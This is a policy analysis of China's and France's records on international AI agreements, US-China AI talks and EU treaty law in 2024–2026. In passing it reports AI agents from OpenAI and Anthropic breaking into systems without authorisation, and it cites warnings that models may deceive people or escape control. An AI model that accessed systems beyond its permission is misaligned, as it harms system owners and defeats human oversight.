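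| Seoul Ministerial Statement (May 2024) | Took part, did not sign | Work towards thresholds for severe risks |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul (September 2024) | Refused | Keep humans in control of military AI, including in nuclear decisions |
| Affirmation with the United States, Lima (November 2024) | Agreed | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands |
| Paris statement (February 2025) | Signed | Make AI open, inclusive, safe and sustainable |
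| Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025) | Its own proposal | Build a widely recognised safety framework and help poorer countries to develop AI |
| A Coruña declaration (February 2026) | Refused | Keep humans responsible for AI weapons, test them and share information on oversight |

At Bletchley Park in Britain, China joined the United States and France in accepting that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and that governments should deal with such risks together. The signatories promised to cooperate on research, but none promised to hold back a model. The Paris statement was even vaguer. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, so China could look more cooperative than Washington without accepting any limits on its models.

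The Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024 came closest to setting a limit. Its signatories agreed to work towards identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and such thresholds could later become legal limits. China took part in the meeting but did not sign the statement.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects China's more encouraging statements. MIRI published the draft treaty and chose the statements as an advocate, but most of the speakers are senior officials. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humans must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Three months later, the Global AI Governance Initiative supported discussing an international institution. In January 2025 Vice Premier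 Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos against reckless competition between countries.

President Xi Jinping went furthest at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and listed laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. A government can take all these measures at home while its companies train ever larger models. Xi also wanted global governance to rest on consensus, which would let China block any rule it opposed.

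### The military AI declarations

China has been more cautious about texts on military AI. In February 2023 it joined some 60 other governments in endorsing the Call to Action at a summit in The Hague. About 60 governments endorsed the more detailed Blueprint for Action in Seoul in September 2024. China attended but did not endorse it. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and neither China nor the United States did.

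Beijing seems to have published no detailed reason for either refusal, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The Blueprint's nuclear passage is an obvious candidate, because it covered actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as the decision itself, and that could include early-warning systems. China can't have objected to the principle of human control as such, since Xi agreed with President Joe Biden in Lima, two months after the Seoul summit, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

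China may have objected more to the forum than to the wording. American allies organised the summits outside the United Nations, and China has long wanted the UN to handle military AI. China's army also wants to use AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the army hopes to make decisions faster than its adversaries, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a report by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. In 2026, the United States' own refusal gave China another reason to refuse. China waited for the United States before ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it seems to be doing the same with the nuclear test ban.

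### Talks from 2023 to September 2026

Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials from both countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed technical risks and global governance, according to a timeline in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) by the state broadcaster's CCTV News. The Chinese delegation also complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round under Biden.

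The Lima statement of November 2024 is the most specific agreement on AI between China and the United States. It says only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it includes no way to check compliance. Neither government gave up much by agreeing, because neither is likely to want AI to make that decision on its own.

The talks resumed with President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance.

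Officials discussed AI again during economic talks the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Expectations were low. On 24 September, the day of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi publicly urged AI safeguards at the White House the same day (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)), so Trump's description of China's position was incomplete at best.

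Late on 25 September the White House announced that the two governments had agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the announcement. CCTV News reported the same three points in Chinese.

### What the incident channel could do

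CCTV News compared the channel with the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. That hotline had a clear purpose, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would trigger use of the new channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

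VOA asked several American specialists how a channel for China and the United States to warn each other of AI incidents might work. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Each government would first need to require its AI developers to report serious incidents to it. The two sides could then agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and hire technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

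An Australian case suggests why the domestic rules matter most. In June 2026 an agent built by the American company OpenAI broke into a government health-data portal while collecting medical data. CCTV News reports that OpenAI did not notice the break-in until a review in August and informed the Australian government on 10 September. A hotline between governments would have carried no warning during those three months, because the American government had nothing to report.

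The reporting rules could be more useful to a future treaty than the hotline. A government that requires developers to report incidents learns more about what they are doing, and it needs that knowledge before it can declare anything to foreign inspectors. Still, a duty to report accidents is much easier to accept than a limit on training.

It is also unclear whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, the president of the Asia Society, told CCTV News in early October that he understood it to be operating. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were still establishing it (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). After the Shenzhen meeting The Straits Times called it an agreement in principle to explore a notification mechanism. Most likely, officials can contact each other but have not settled what to report.

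### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. News reports soon credited them with two agreements on AI, one about "guardrails" and the other about military decisions. The reports of both agreements trace back to spoken remarks by American officials.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed a definition. The English wording may not be Trump's own, because the article converts sums of money into yen and appears to be translated from Japanese.

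KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) is a firmer source. It reports that Trump told reporters at the White House the next day, 20 November, that the technology might be "too super" and that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of the guardrails' content, date or method. The word "minimum" is therefore uncertain, but Trump did claim an agreement to create guardrails.

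This claim is hard to reconcile with his remarks a day earlier at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA. He may distinguish between a deal between two presidents and rules imposed by an international body. If so, he could accept something like the two-country council in MIRI's draft treaty more easily than a UN institution. But Trump's guardrails could be no more than the dialogue and channel already agreed in September.

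Bessent, who attended the meeting, told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not launch major military action on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This understanding would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. VOA reports that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it or what counts as major military action, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

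China's account of its talks with the United States was friendly but not very specific. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China called the talks constructive and its account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, while the United States had not yet published an account.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
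| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | Artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same, and a path to global governance with the UN at the centre |
| Guardrails | Trump says the two presidents will create them jointly | A general pledge to cooperate more on AI |
| Military AI | Bessent says humans must take part in major military decisions | A general call to keep AI under human control |
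| Chips | Trump would sell China only older ones | Not mentioned in the account of the Shenzhen meeting |

The White House claimed in September that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", but three days later Guo still called the talks the artificial intelligence dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This disagreement is harmless, but it shows why spoken accounts of a summit are a poor basis for a treaty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the two governments' accounts also differed in May, when the White House mentioned rare earths and China's main statement did not.

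If China regarded the military understanding as a commitment, it could have published it, as it did with the Lima statement. Its silence doesn't prove Bessent wrong. Xi may have agreed in conversation to a principle that his government doesn't want in writing, or Bessent may have taken a general remark about human control to be more specific than it was. Until Beijing confirms the understanding, it is weak evidence of what China would sign.

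### The November round and the Miami summit

In the September agreement, the two governments promised another exchange on AI by November. The Korea Times had interpreted this as the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen, in which case they kept the promise. If it meant a working session of specialists, they seem to have missed the deadline, since neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of officials in November.

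Bessent had described more ambitious plans. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes him as saying in a speech reported on 11 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Yeni Şafak reports that he also wanted protocols for AI agents that escape control and for keeping cyber and biological weapons away from terrorists and other groups. Shared testing methods would help a treaty, because inspectors need an agreed way to judge what a model can do. But the two governments would have to compare results on real models, and their companies compete with each other.

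Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The known agenda is mostly economic, and AsiaOne expects them to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. They could also agree on what the AI guardrails would contain, but neither side has announced a text. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needs to prevent further export controls and should negotiate "night and day" with friendly members of Trump's team before Miami. If she is right, talks on AI safety may be useful to Beijing partly because they keep those conversations going.

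### Reasons to expect that China would sign

One reason is that the Communist Party tolerates no independent centre of power in China, and an AI system that nobody could control would be one. The Party already regulates AI closely. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security review before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. But those rules exempt research that a company keeps to itself, so they restrict deployment and not the training of new models. The Party can also tighten control at home without letting foreign inspectors in.

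Domestic controls would not protect China from a dangerous American system, however. A Chinese leader who feared superintelligence would need a treaty to stop the United States from building it. So would a leader who expected the United States to control superintelligence and use it against China. This second leader is the pessimistic follower in the earlier model, who prefers a freeze even if AI is perfectly safe.

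Senior Chinese scientists take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. MIRI quotes Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, who warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people and spoke of existential risks. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, and he signed that year's open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In April 2026 he said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Yao, Zeng and the policy scholar Xue Lan all help lead China's AI safety institute.

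These scientists are respected, and the Party lets them say such things in public. This is good evidence that Beijing finds the subject acceptable to discuss, but much weaker evidence that it agrees with them. Governments often let respected scientists attend foreign conferences and then ignore their advice. In the 1950s and 1960s, physicists from both superpowers called for far deeper nuclear disarmament than their governments accepted.

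Chinese companies have made safety commitments too. Zhipu AI signed an international set in Seoul in May 2024, and that December 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set, promising to test models for dangers and employ safety teams. The commitments are voluntary, and companies judge their own compliance. They suggest that Chinese developers could supply some of the test results an inspector would want, but they are little evidence that the companies would accept a freeze.

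### Reasons to expect a refusal

In 2017 the Chinese government set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI devices and agents to 90 per cent of the economy's relevant uses by the same year. Under a freeze, companies could still pursue much of AI Plus with existing models, which the draft treaty would let them keep. The 2017 goal would be harder to reconcile with a freeze that left American models ahead.

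China's belief that it can catch up is a bigger obstacle. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, argued at a panel reported by VOA that the United States leads but China remains close enough to think it can catch up. He thinks the September agreement may be near the limit of what the relationship allows. China's belief could weaken, because the November rule on foreign data centres will reduce its computing power if the United States enforces it, and Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If China slowly fell further behind, it would have more reason to sign. But it would also be less dangerous outside the treaty, so the United States might be less willing to offer concessions for its signature.

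China also dislikes intrusive inspections. In the 1990s it fought to make inspections under the nuclear test ban hard to approve. Yet it accepts routine inspections of its chemical industry, so its objection isn't absolute. Inspections under an AI treaty would be more intrusive, because inspectors would need to learn what individual data centres had been computing, including some that do military work. Under the draft treaty, many of the inspectors would also be American. The draft's veto would protect China from a challenge inspection but make American leaders less willing to trust the treaty.

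Chinese commentators often express distrust of American motives. Before the September summit, state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing the AI race, and they expected further controls on China, according to Asia Times. The November rule came out three days before Trump met Xi, which must have seemed to confirm their suspicions. Verification can reduce distrust about cheating, but it can't show whether the other side wants a freeze because it thinks AI is dangerous or because it is ahead.

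Chinese distrust also affects how American calls to slow down sound in Beijing. By November 2026 these calls had reached Congress, where Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. A CCTV News programme that October on the two countries' AI relations described an American public anxious about an AI doomsday. It dwelt on American failures, including OpenAI's intrusions and a military AI system that mistook a merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material. It also quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who argued that rivals can cooperate because no country wants AI to take over. A viewer could easily conclude that American companies are reckless and that the two governments should talk. Neither conclusion implies that Chinese companies should stop, and Chinese officials do not appear to have said publicly whether Chinese companies would.

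### How much the statements should count

Warnings about AI cost a government almost nothing, so a China that would never accept limits might make them anyway. A numerical example shows how much this matters. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China would sign a restriction on reasonable terms. A willing China would issue warnings like Xi's with a probability of 95 per cent, and an unwilling China with a probability of 80 per cent. After hearing the warnings, the observer should put the chance at

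(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 23 per cent,

which is hardly more than before.

If China let foreign inspectors test a monitoring device in one of its large data centres, the same calculation would put the probability that China is willing at about 71 per cent. This assumes a 30 per cent chance that a willing China would allow the test and a 3 per cent chance that an unwilling one would. The figures are invented, but an observer can learn more from one step that an unwilling China would probably avoid than from years of speeches.

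China declined to endorse the Seoul Ministerial Statement and two declarations on military AI, although none of them was binding. It evidently considers what it signs, which makes its signatures a little more informative than if it endorsed every harmless text. But the texts it declined were the ones that came closest to real restrictions, so its record is weaker evidence that it would sign an enforceable treaty.

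The Lima statement remains the best evidence that China might sign. In it, China accepted a written limit on a military use of AI, jointly with its main rival and outside the UN. But China probably didn't want to use AI that way anyway, just as France probably didn't want to spread nuclear weapons when it promised in 1968 not to.

### What Beijing has asked for in return

China has never said what it would want in return for accepting limits on frontier AI, since nobody with the power to bargain has asked it to accept any. Its general demands have been fairly steady. In the Global AI Governance Initiative it opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for sanctions and export controls. It also wants all countries to have an equal right to develop AI, poorer countries to receive help, and the UN to play the central role. Guo repeated the demand for a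 central UN role in September 2026, and China has started an AI organisation of its own.

These demands fit badly with a freeze like the one in MIRI's draft. The draft would give China a veto that almost no other country has, which is more power than Beijing publicly asks for. But China presents itself as the defender of countries without advanced AI, and it announced AI partnerships with 28 of them at the Shanghai conference in July, according to Asia Times. It would have to explain to those partners why it had joined the United States in barring them from frontier AI. They might not mind much if they received access to existing models, but China would want their support before signing. Developing countries seem to have influenced China's position on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995.

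China's more practical demand is relief from export controls. It raised the controls at the Geneva talks in 2024, but left them out of its account of the Shenzhen meeting and let its ministries protest separately. Beijing may be keeping AI safety apart from the chip dispute so that a quarrel over one doesn't end talks on the other. A negotiator who wanted a freeze would probably have to link the two again, because easing the controls is the main thing the United States can offer.

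### Who in China would decide

Under China's constitution, the State Council, the central government, concludes treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress then decides whether to ratify important ones, and the president carries out its decision. A treaty would need ratification if it required changes to Chinese law or if its own terms called for ratification. The Standing Committee meets about every two months and can act quickly.

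China can also leave a treaty unratified. The government sent the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the legislature about 25 years ago, and it is still pending there. This is because the leadership has chosen not to proceed, not because the legislature is resisting, and leaving the procedure unfinished is a convenient way to signal that choice.

The Party's Politburo Standing Committee would make the real decision, and above all Xi, who leads the Party and the state and chairs the commission that commands the army. Several organisations would try to influence him. China's delegation to the 2024 talks in Geneva included the foreign, science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Party's foreign affairs office. The planning agency and the industry ministry have growth targets to meet, while the internet regulator's power comes from controlling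 AI. The army would also have its own view of a treaty that let American inspectors into data centres.

Xi could therefore get a treaty approved much faster than an American president, who needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Because of this difference, China would probably wait for the Senate, as it seems to have done with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

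## France's record on AI agreements and the part played by EU law

France, like China, has called for an international body to govern AI but has not proposed a limit on how capable models may become. It also wants French companies to build stronger models as fast as they can. President Emmanuel Macron, who leaves office in May 2027, has pursued both aims, sometimes within weeks of each other. The European Union would probably have to conclude part of an AI treaty, so a French president could not commit France to the whole treaty alone.

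### Building faster

Late in 2023 the EU was finishing its AI Act, and the European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. Mistral, then seven months old, had lobbied against the duties. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) reports that France's opposition almost caused the Act to fail. France then accepted a compromise that kept the duties but exempted free, open-source models from some of them. All 27 member governments approved the law in 2024.

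At the time, French officials doubted that frontier models were very dangerous. France had signed the Bletchley Declaration on catastrophic risks in November 2023, but a few months later a government-appointed commission largely dismissed those risks as hype. According to Pouget, the commission also attacked an American order that made cloud companies report foreigners who used their computers to train powerful models. The commission called the order an attempt to slow down foreign AI, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American domination. Under the draft treaty, American inspectors would learn far more about a French training run than cloud companies had to report under that order.

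At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private and much of it foreign. "Europe will accelerate, France will accelerate," he said, as quoted in *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, an article by the French AI safety organisation CeSIA.

One of the largest projects is a data-centre campus at Fouju, southeast of Paris. It came up at a parliamentary inquiry's hearing on 12 May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch*, 2026). The deputy Arnaud Saint-Martin said that the Abu Dhabi fund MGX was providing €35 billion and that the site would draw 1.4 to 1.6 gigawatts. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, replied that his company had only a very small stake. Part of the campus will supply Mistral and another part will supply the hyperscalers, the largest and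 mostly American cloud companies, so some of France's acceleration consists of hosting Mistral's competitors.

Macron went further in December 2026, when he defended "permanent acceleration" at the Adopt AI conference. According to Alliancy, he said Europe had no choice but to be in the race, and he wanted its public investment to match that of the United States and China. He also rejected "anxiety and the refusal of innovation", which he thought would make Europe lose its prosperity and eventually its social model. He was talking about companies that hesitate to adopt AI, not a treaty, but a president who wanted a freeze would probably have put this differently.

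### Calls for international control

The Paris summit also produced the joint statement that China signed and the United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain, by contrast, wanted more practical detail on global governance and more attention to national security. The statement's priorities included avoiding market concentration, an issue France has continued to raise.

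France changed its tone on risk after two series of accidents in the summer of 2026. Models from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, and models from Anthropic entered a company's systems without permission. Foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot explained his response in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). France, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September, judged the danger serious enough to call a meeting. Barrot described models that act outside the limits their designers set as a very real threat, a view far from the French commission's conclusion two years earlier.

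The Council's meeting on 23 September was its first high-level session on the most advanced AI systems, though it had discussed AI six times before, according to Lautier's *OpenAI et Anthropic demandent à l'ONU d'encadrer l'IA, Washington refuse*. France invited the researcher Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face to open it. The boldest proposal reported from the session came from one of these guests, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who suggested international verification and a speed limit on models that improve themselves, modelled on Cold War arms control. France defended an international framework and said that a few companies in a handful of countries should not control AI's development, according to FrenchWeb's *À l’ONU, les patrons de l’IA prennent place à la table*. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected both new global structures and any halt to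 development. The session ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

Two days later Macron received Pope Leo XIV, whose first encyclical was about AI, and called for an international organisation. The organisation would reconcile technological progress with justice and humanism, according to Cooperativa's *Macron pidió a León XIV crear una organización internacional* (2026). Noovo Info's *IA* (2026) quotes Macron as saying that governments must not let the best models end up "in a few hands" or let rapid advances lead to a loss of control.

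On 30 October, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister held a video meeting on how to bring advanced AI under oversight. According to Elbalad News, Barrot wrote afterwards that the world needed common rules and mechanisms to ensure compliance. This is the closest a French minister has come to calling for an enforceable agreement, but he did not say what the rules should forbid.

| Date | Occasion | On building AI | On controlling it |
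|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Paris summit | €109 billion of investment | A joint statement in favour of open, inclusive and safe AI |
| February 2026 | Macron in New Delhi | Independence from the leading powers | Rules against abuse, and protection for children |
| 23 September 2026 | France at the Security Council | Not only by a few companies in a handful of countries | An international framework |
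| 25 September 2026 | Macron before the Pope | Technological progress, reconciled with justice | An organisation to prevent concentration and loss of control |
| 30 October 2026 | Barrot after the video meeting | No position | Common rules and mechanisms to ensure compliance |
| December 2026 | Macron at Adopt AI | "Permanent acceleration" | Public trust, and retraining for workers |

Neither Macron nor Barrot seems to have proposed a limit on development on any of these occasions. Macron's New Delhi speech, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), is mostly about investment. He argued that no single power was bound to dominate and that no country should be merely a market for foreign models.

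Concentration and loss of control also call for different remedies. The obvious remedy for a few companies owning the best models is to make such models more widely available, and France has promoted open-source AI since at least 2018. But anyone with a copy of an open model can train it further in secret, so this policy would make a freeze harder to verify. Only Macron's worry about losing control could lead to a limit on capabilities, and he has been much less specific about how he would address that risk.

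### Who can commit France to a treaty

Under Article 52 of the French Constitution, the president negotiates and ratifies treaties. Article 53 also requires an act of parliament for some of them, including treaties on international organisation and those that commit public money or change matters governed by statute. An enforceable AI treaty would almost certainly need such an act, and so would a treaty setting up the organisation Macron has proposed.

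The Constitutional Council can be a further obstacle. If it finds that a treaty conflicts with the Constitution, Article 54 requires France to amend the Constitution before ratifying. France had to do this in 1999 to join the International Criminal Court. One of the Council's objections was that the court's prosecutor could carry out some investigations in France without French authorities present. The Council might object to American and Chinese inspectors in French data centres for the same reason, unless French officials went with them. But France ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspections, without amending the Constitution.

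France may lack the power to decide alone on part of an AI treaty. Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives the EU exclusive power to conclude an international agreement in so far as the agreement "may affect common rules or alter their scope". Once member states have adopted a common law, they may not undermine it through separate agreements with countries outside the EU. This principle goes back to a 1971 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about a road transport agreement.

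The AI Act contains common rules of this kind. It treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but may train a model of any size. The draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Almost no new model could then lawfully reach the EU's threshold, so the treaty would alter the scope of the common rules.

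The European Commission would negotiate this part of the treaty for all 27 members. Their governments would normally approve it by a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 governments representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, and the European Parliament would have to consent. The treaty could therefore bind France even if France voted against it. To block it, France would need at least three other governments on its side, and the group would have to represent more than 35 per cent of the population. France, Germany and Italy, which resisted the AI Act's duties in 2023, have about 47 per cent, so they would need one more government.

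Defence is different because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Mistral's general-purpose models stay under the Act because the company works for the bank BNP Paribas as well as the armed forces, so their use is not exclusively military. But France itself would have to agree to a treaty that limited military training runs or let inspectors examine the supercomputers that simulate its nuclear weapons.

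| Part of an AI treaty | Who would probably decide for France | How |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on models for the civilian market | The EU | Qualified majority of governments, with the European Parliament's consent |
| Limits on military AI, access to defence sites | France | Ratification by the president, with an act of parliament |
| One treaty covering both | The EU and each member state | Both procedures |

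A treaty that covered both would probably be a mixed agreement, which the EU and its member states join together. Such an agreement can largely take effect without ratification by the French parliament. Most of the EU's trade agreement with Canada has applied provisionally since 2017, although the French Senate voted against ratifying it in March 2024.

Negotiators could also open the treaty only to states, as with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The EU could then authorise its members to join in its place. EU law would therefore not stop France from joining an AI treaty, but would make it hard for France to join long before Germany, or to hold out alone on civilian AI once the other members had agreed.

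### The Council of Europe's convention

One binding AI treaty has already gone through this process. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, the United States, Britain, Israel, Norway, Iceland, Moldova, Georgia, Andorra and San Marino signed that day.

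Neither France nor any other EU member signed the Council of Europe's AI convention individually. The European Commission signed for the whole Union, because the convention covers much of the same ground as the AI Act and the EU intends to apply it mainly through that law. The lack of a French signature therefore does not indicate reluctance, unlike France's absence from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

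The convention requires much less of governments than a freeze would. They must ensure that AI is consistent with human rights, assess its risks and give victims a way to complain. Each party can either apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or take other suitable measures. A conference of the parties reviews their reports but can't impose penalties.

The convention also leaves out national defence, does not oblige parties to apply it to national security, and exempts most research on systems that are not yet available for use. These exclusions made it easier for the United States to sign. They also explain why the EU could sign without its members, since it did not have to promise anything about their armies. A freeze on frontier AI would have to cover what the convention omits, so the EU's signature alone would not be enough.

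### Mistral and the armed forces

Mensch told the parliamentary inquiry under oath that he and his two co-founders had started Mistral in April 2023 to counter an emerging American oligopoly. By May 2026 the company had 1,000 employees, was spending €1 billion a year on research and development, and hoped to reach €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. About 75 per cent of its sales were in Europe.

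Mensch wanted the deputies to think of sovereignty as bargaining power, not isolation. He argued that if Europe imports all its digital services from the United States, it has nothing to threaten or trade with. He expected European companies to be spending about €1 trillion a year on AI within three to four years, equivalent to 10 per cent of their wage bill. If they bought it all abroad, Europe's trade deficit would grow by the same amount. Mensch sells AI, and he extrapolated the forecast from Mistral's own spending. But his argument matters for a freeze, because Europeans would keep paying for existing American models while Mistral could not train a better one.

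He also thought time was short, because he expected richer foreign companies to claim France's surplus electricity within two years. This makes a long pause in French development look especially damaging to Mistral, unless the treaty also stopped foreign companies from building data centres in France.

Mensch was sceptical about the dangers of frontier models. He accused an American competitor of marketing through fear, and said Mistral's models could find all the software flaws that people had credited Anthropic's Mythos with finding. Assemblée nationale records no test that supports this claim. He also argued that compliance costs favour large companies and that American firms have far more lobbyists in Brussels. His compliance team has five people, which he called manageable for Mistral but frightening for someone starting a company.

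The armed forces have a more direct interest. Mistral supplies the French military and does not claim a say in how it uses the products. Mensch told the deputies that Russia was using AI in drones on a large scale, and that France could not deter attacks with conventional forces unless it mastered the technology from end to end. Later in May, when the Pope called for international regulation and warned against AI in warfare, Mensch answered that Europe needs its own capabilities as long as adversaries threaten it (RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* (2026)).

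Existing models might meet many of the French army's immediate needs, but its generals would want to know that Russia's models were not improving. Their support for a freeze would therefore depend heavily on whether Russia joined and how well inspectors could check compliance. France endorsed the non-binding 2024 Seoul Blueprint on military AI, which China refused to endorse. France gave up little, having already promised in 2022, with Britain and the United States, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions.

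### Public opinion and the 2027 election

French voters appear less keen than their president on accelerating AI. In an OpinionWay poll that CeSIA commissioned and published in spring 2026, only 8 per cent wanted to speed up AI development in France and Europe, while 42 per cent wanted to slow it down sharply or pause it temporarily. Asked what should guide AI above all, 62 per cent chose safety, rights and ethics, and 21 per cent chose performance and innovation. Three-quarters feared losing control of some AI systems.

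These figures need some caution because CeSIA favours stricter rules and its article omits the sample size, the dates and the full wording of the questions. The 42 per cent combines people who want a pause with people who only want slower progress, and about half of those polled chose neither of these options nor acceleration. Nearly eight in ten supported international agreements to ban AI uses and capabilities that threaten human life or fundamental rights, but few people would defend such uses. None of the published figures measures support for a treaty that would stop Mistral from training better models.

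The poll suggests that a president who signed a restriction would not face a hostile public. It is weaker evidence about whether voters would demand one. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reports that the group Pause IA called a march in Paris for 14 November, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to ask for an international treaty. The route fits the view that those two countries have to stop first.

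Macron can't run again in April 2027, so his successor would probably negotiate any treaty and would certainly have to ratify it. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the candidate of the left-wing party La France insoumise, praised Macron's call as a step towards a world AI authority. Socialist leader Olivier Faure, who is seeking his camp's nomination, proposed yearly meetings of leaders and experts, modelled on the UN climate conferences. He also wants a national agency to test AI systems before they go on sale, much as regulators test medicines. Noovo Info reports both positions, and neither includes a cap on development.

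The National Rally, which led first-round presidential polls throughout 2025, has long wanted to take powers back from the EU. It would probably object to a treaty that the EU concluded for France, even if it agreed with the limits on AI. A treaty also needs parliament's approval, so the legislative elections that may follow the presidential election could matter just as much.

### Would sovereignty make France refuse?

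France could plausibly refuse a freeze to protect its sovereignty, as it refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. It could also welcome one, because a country far behind the frontier gives up little and gains a lot when the leading countries stop.

The AI Act dispute seems to support the first prediction. France resisted the duties on powerful models because they would also apply to Mistral, even though they affected American companies most. But the dispute is a weak test because the Act did not slow research outside Europe. France would have accepted some of the burden of a freeze without its main benefit, which is stopping the leaders from getting further ahead.

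Sovereignty can also be a reason to sign. Dependence on American models troubles French officials at least as much as foreign inspectors would, especially since the cut-off of June 2026. In the earlier hypothetical model, a France that sees this dependence as the greater threat to its sovereignty might value an American victory at only 40 and a freeze at 45. It would then sign even if it thought AI perfectly safe. A France that sees foreign inspectors as the greater threat might value an American victory at 60 and a freeze at 30. It would then sign only if it put the chance of catastrophe above 50 per cent.

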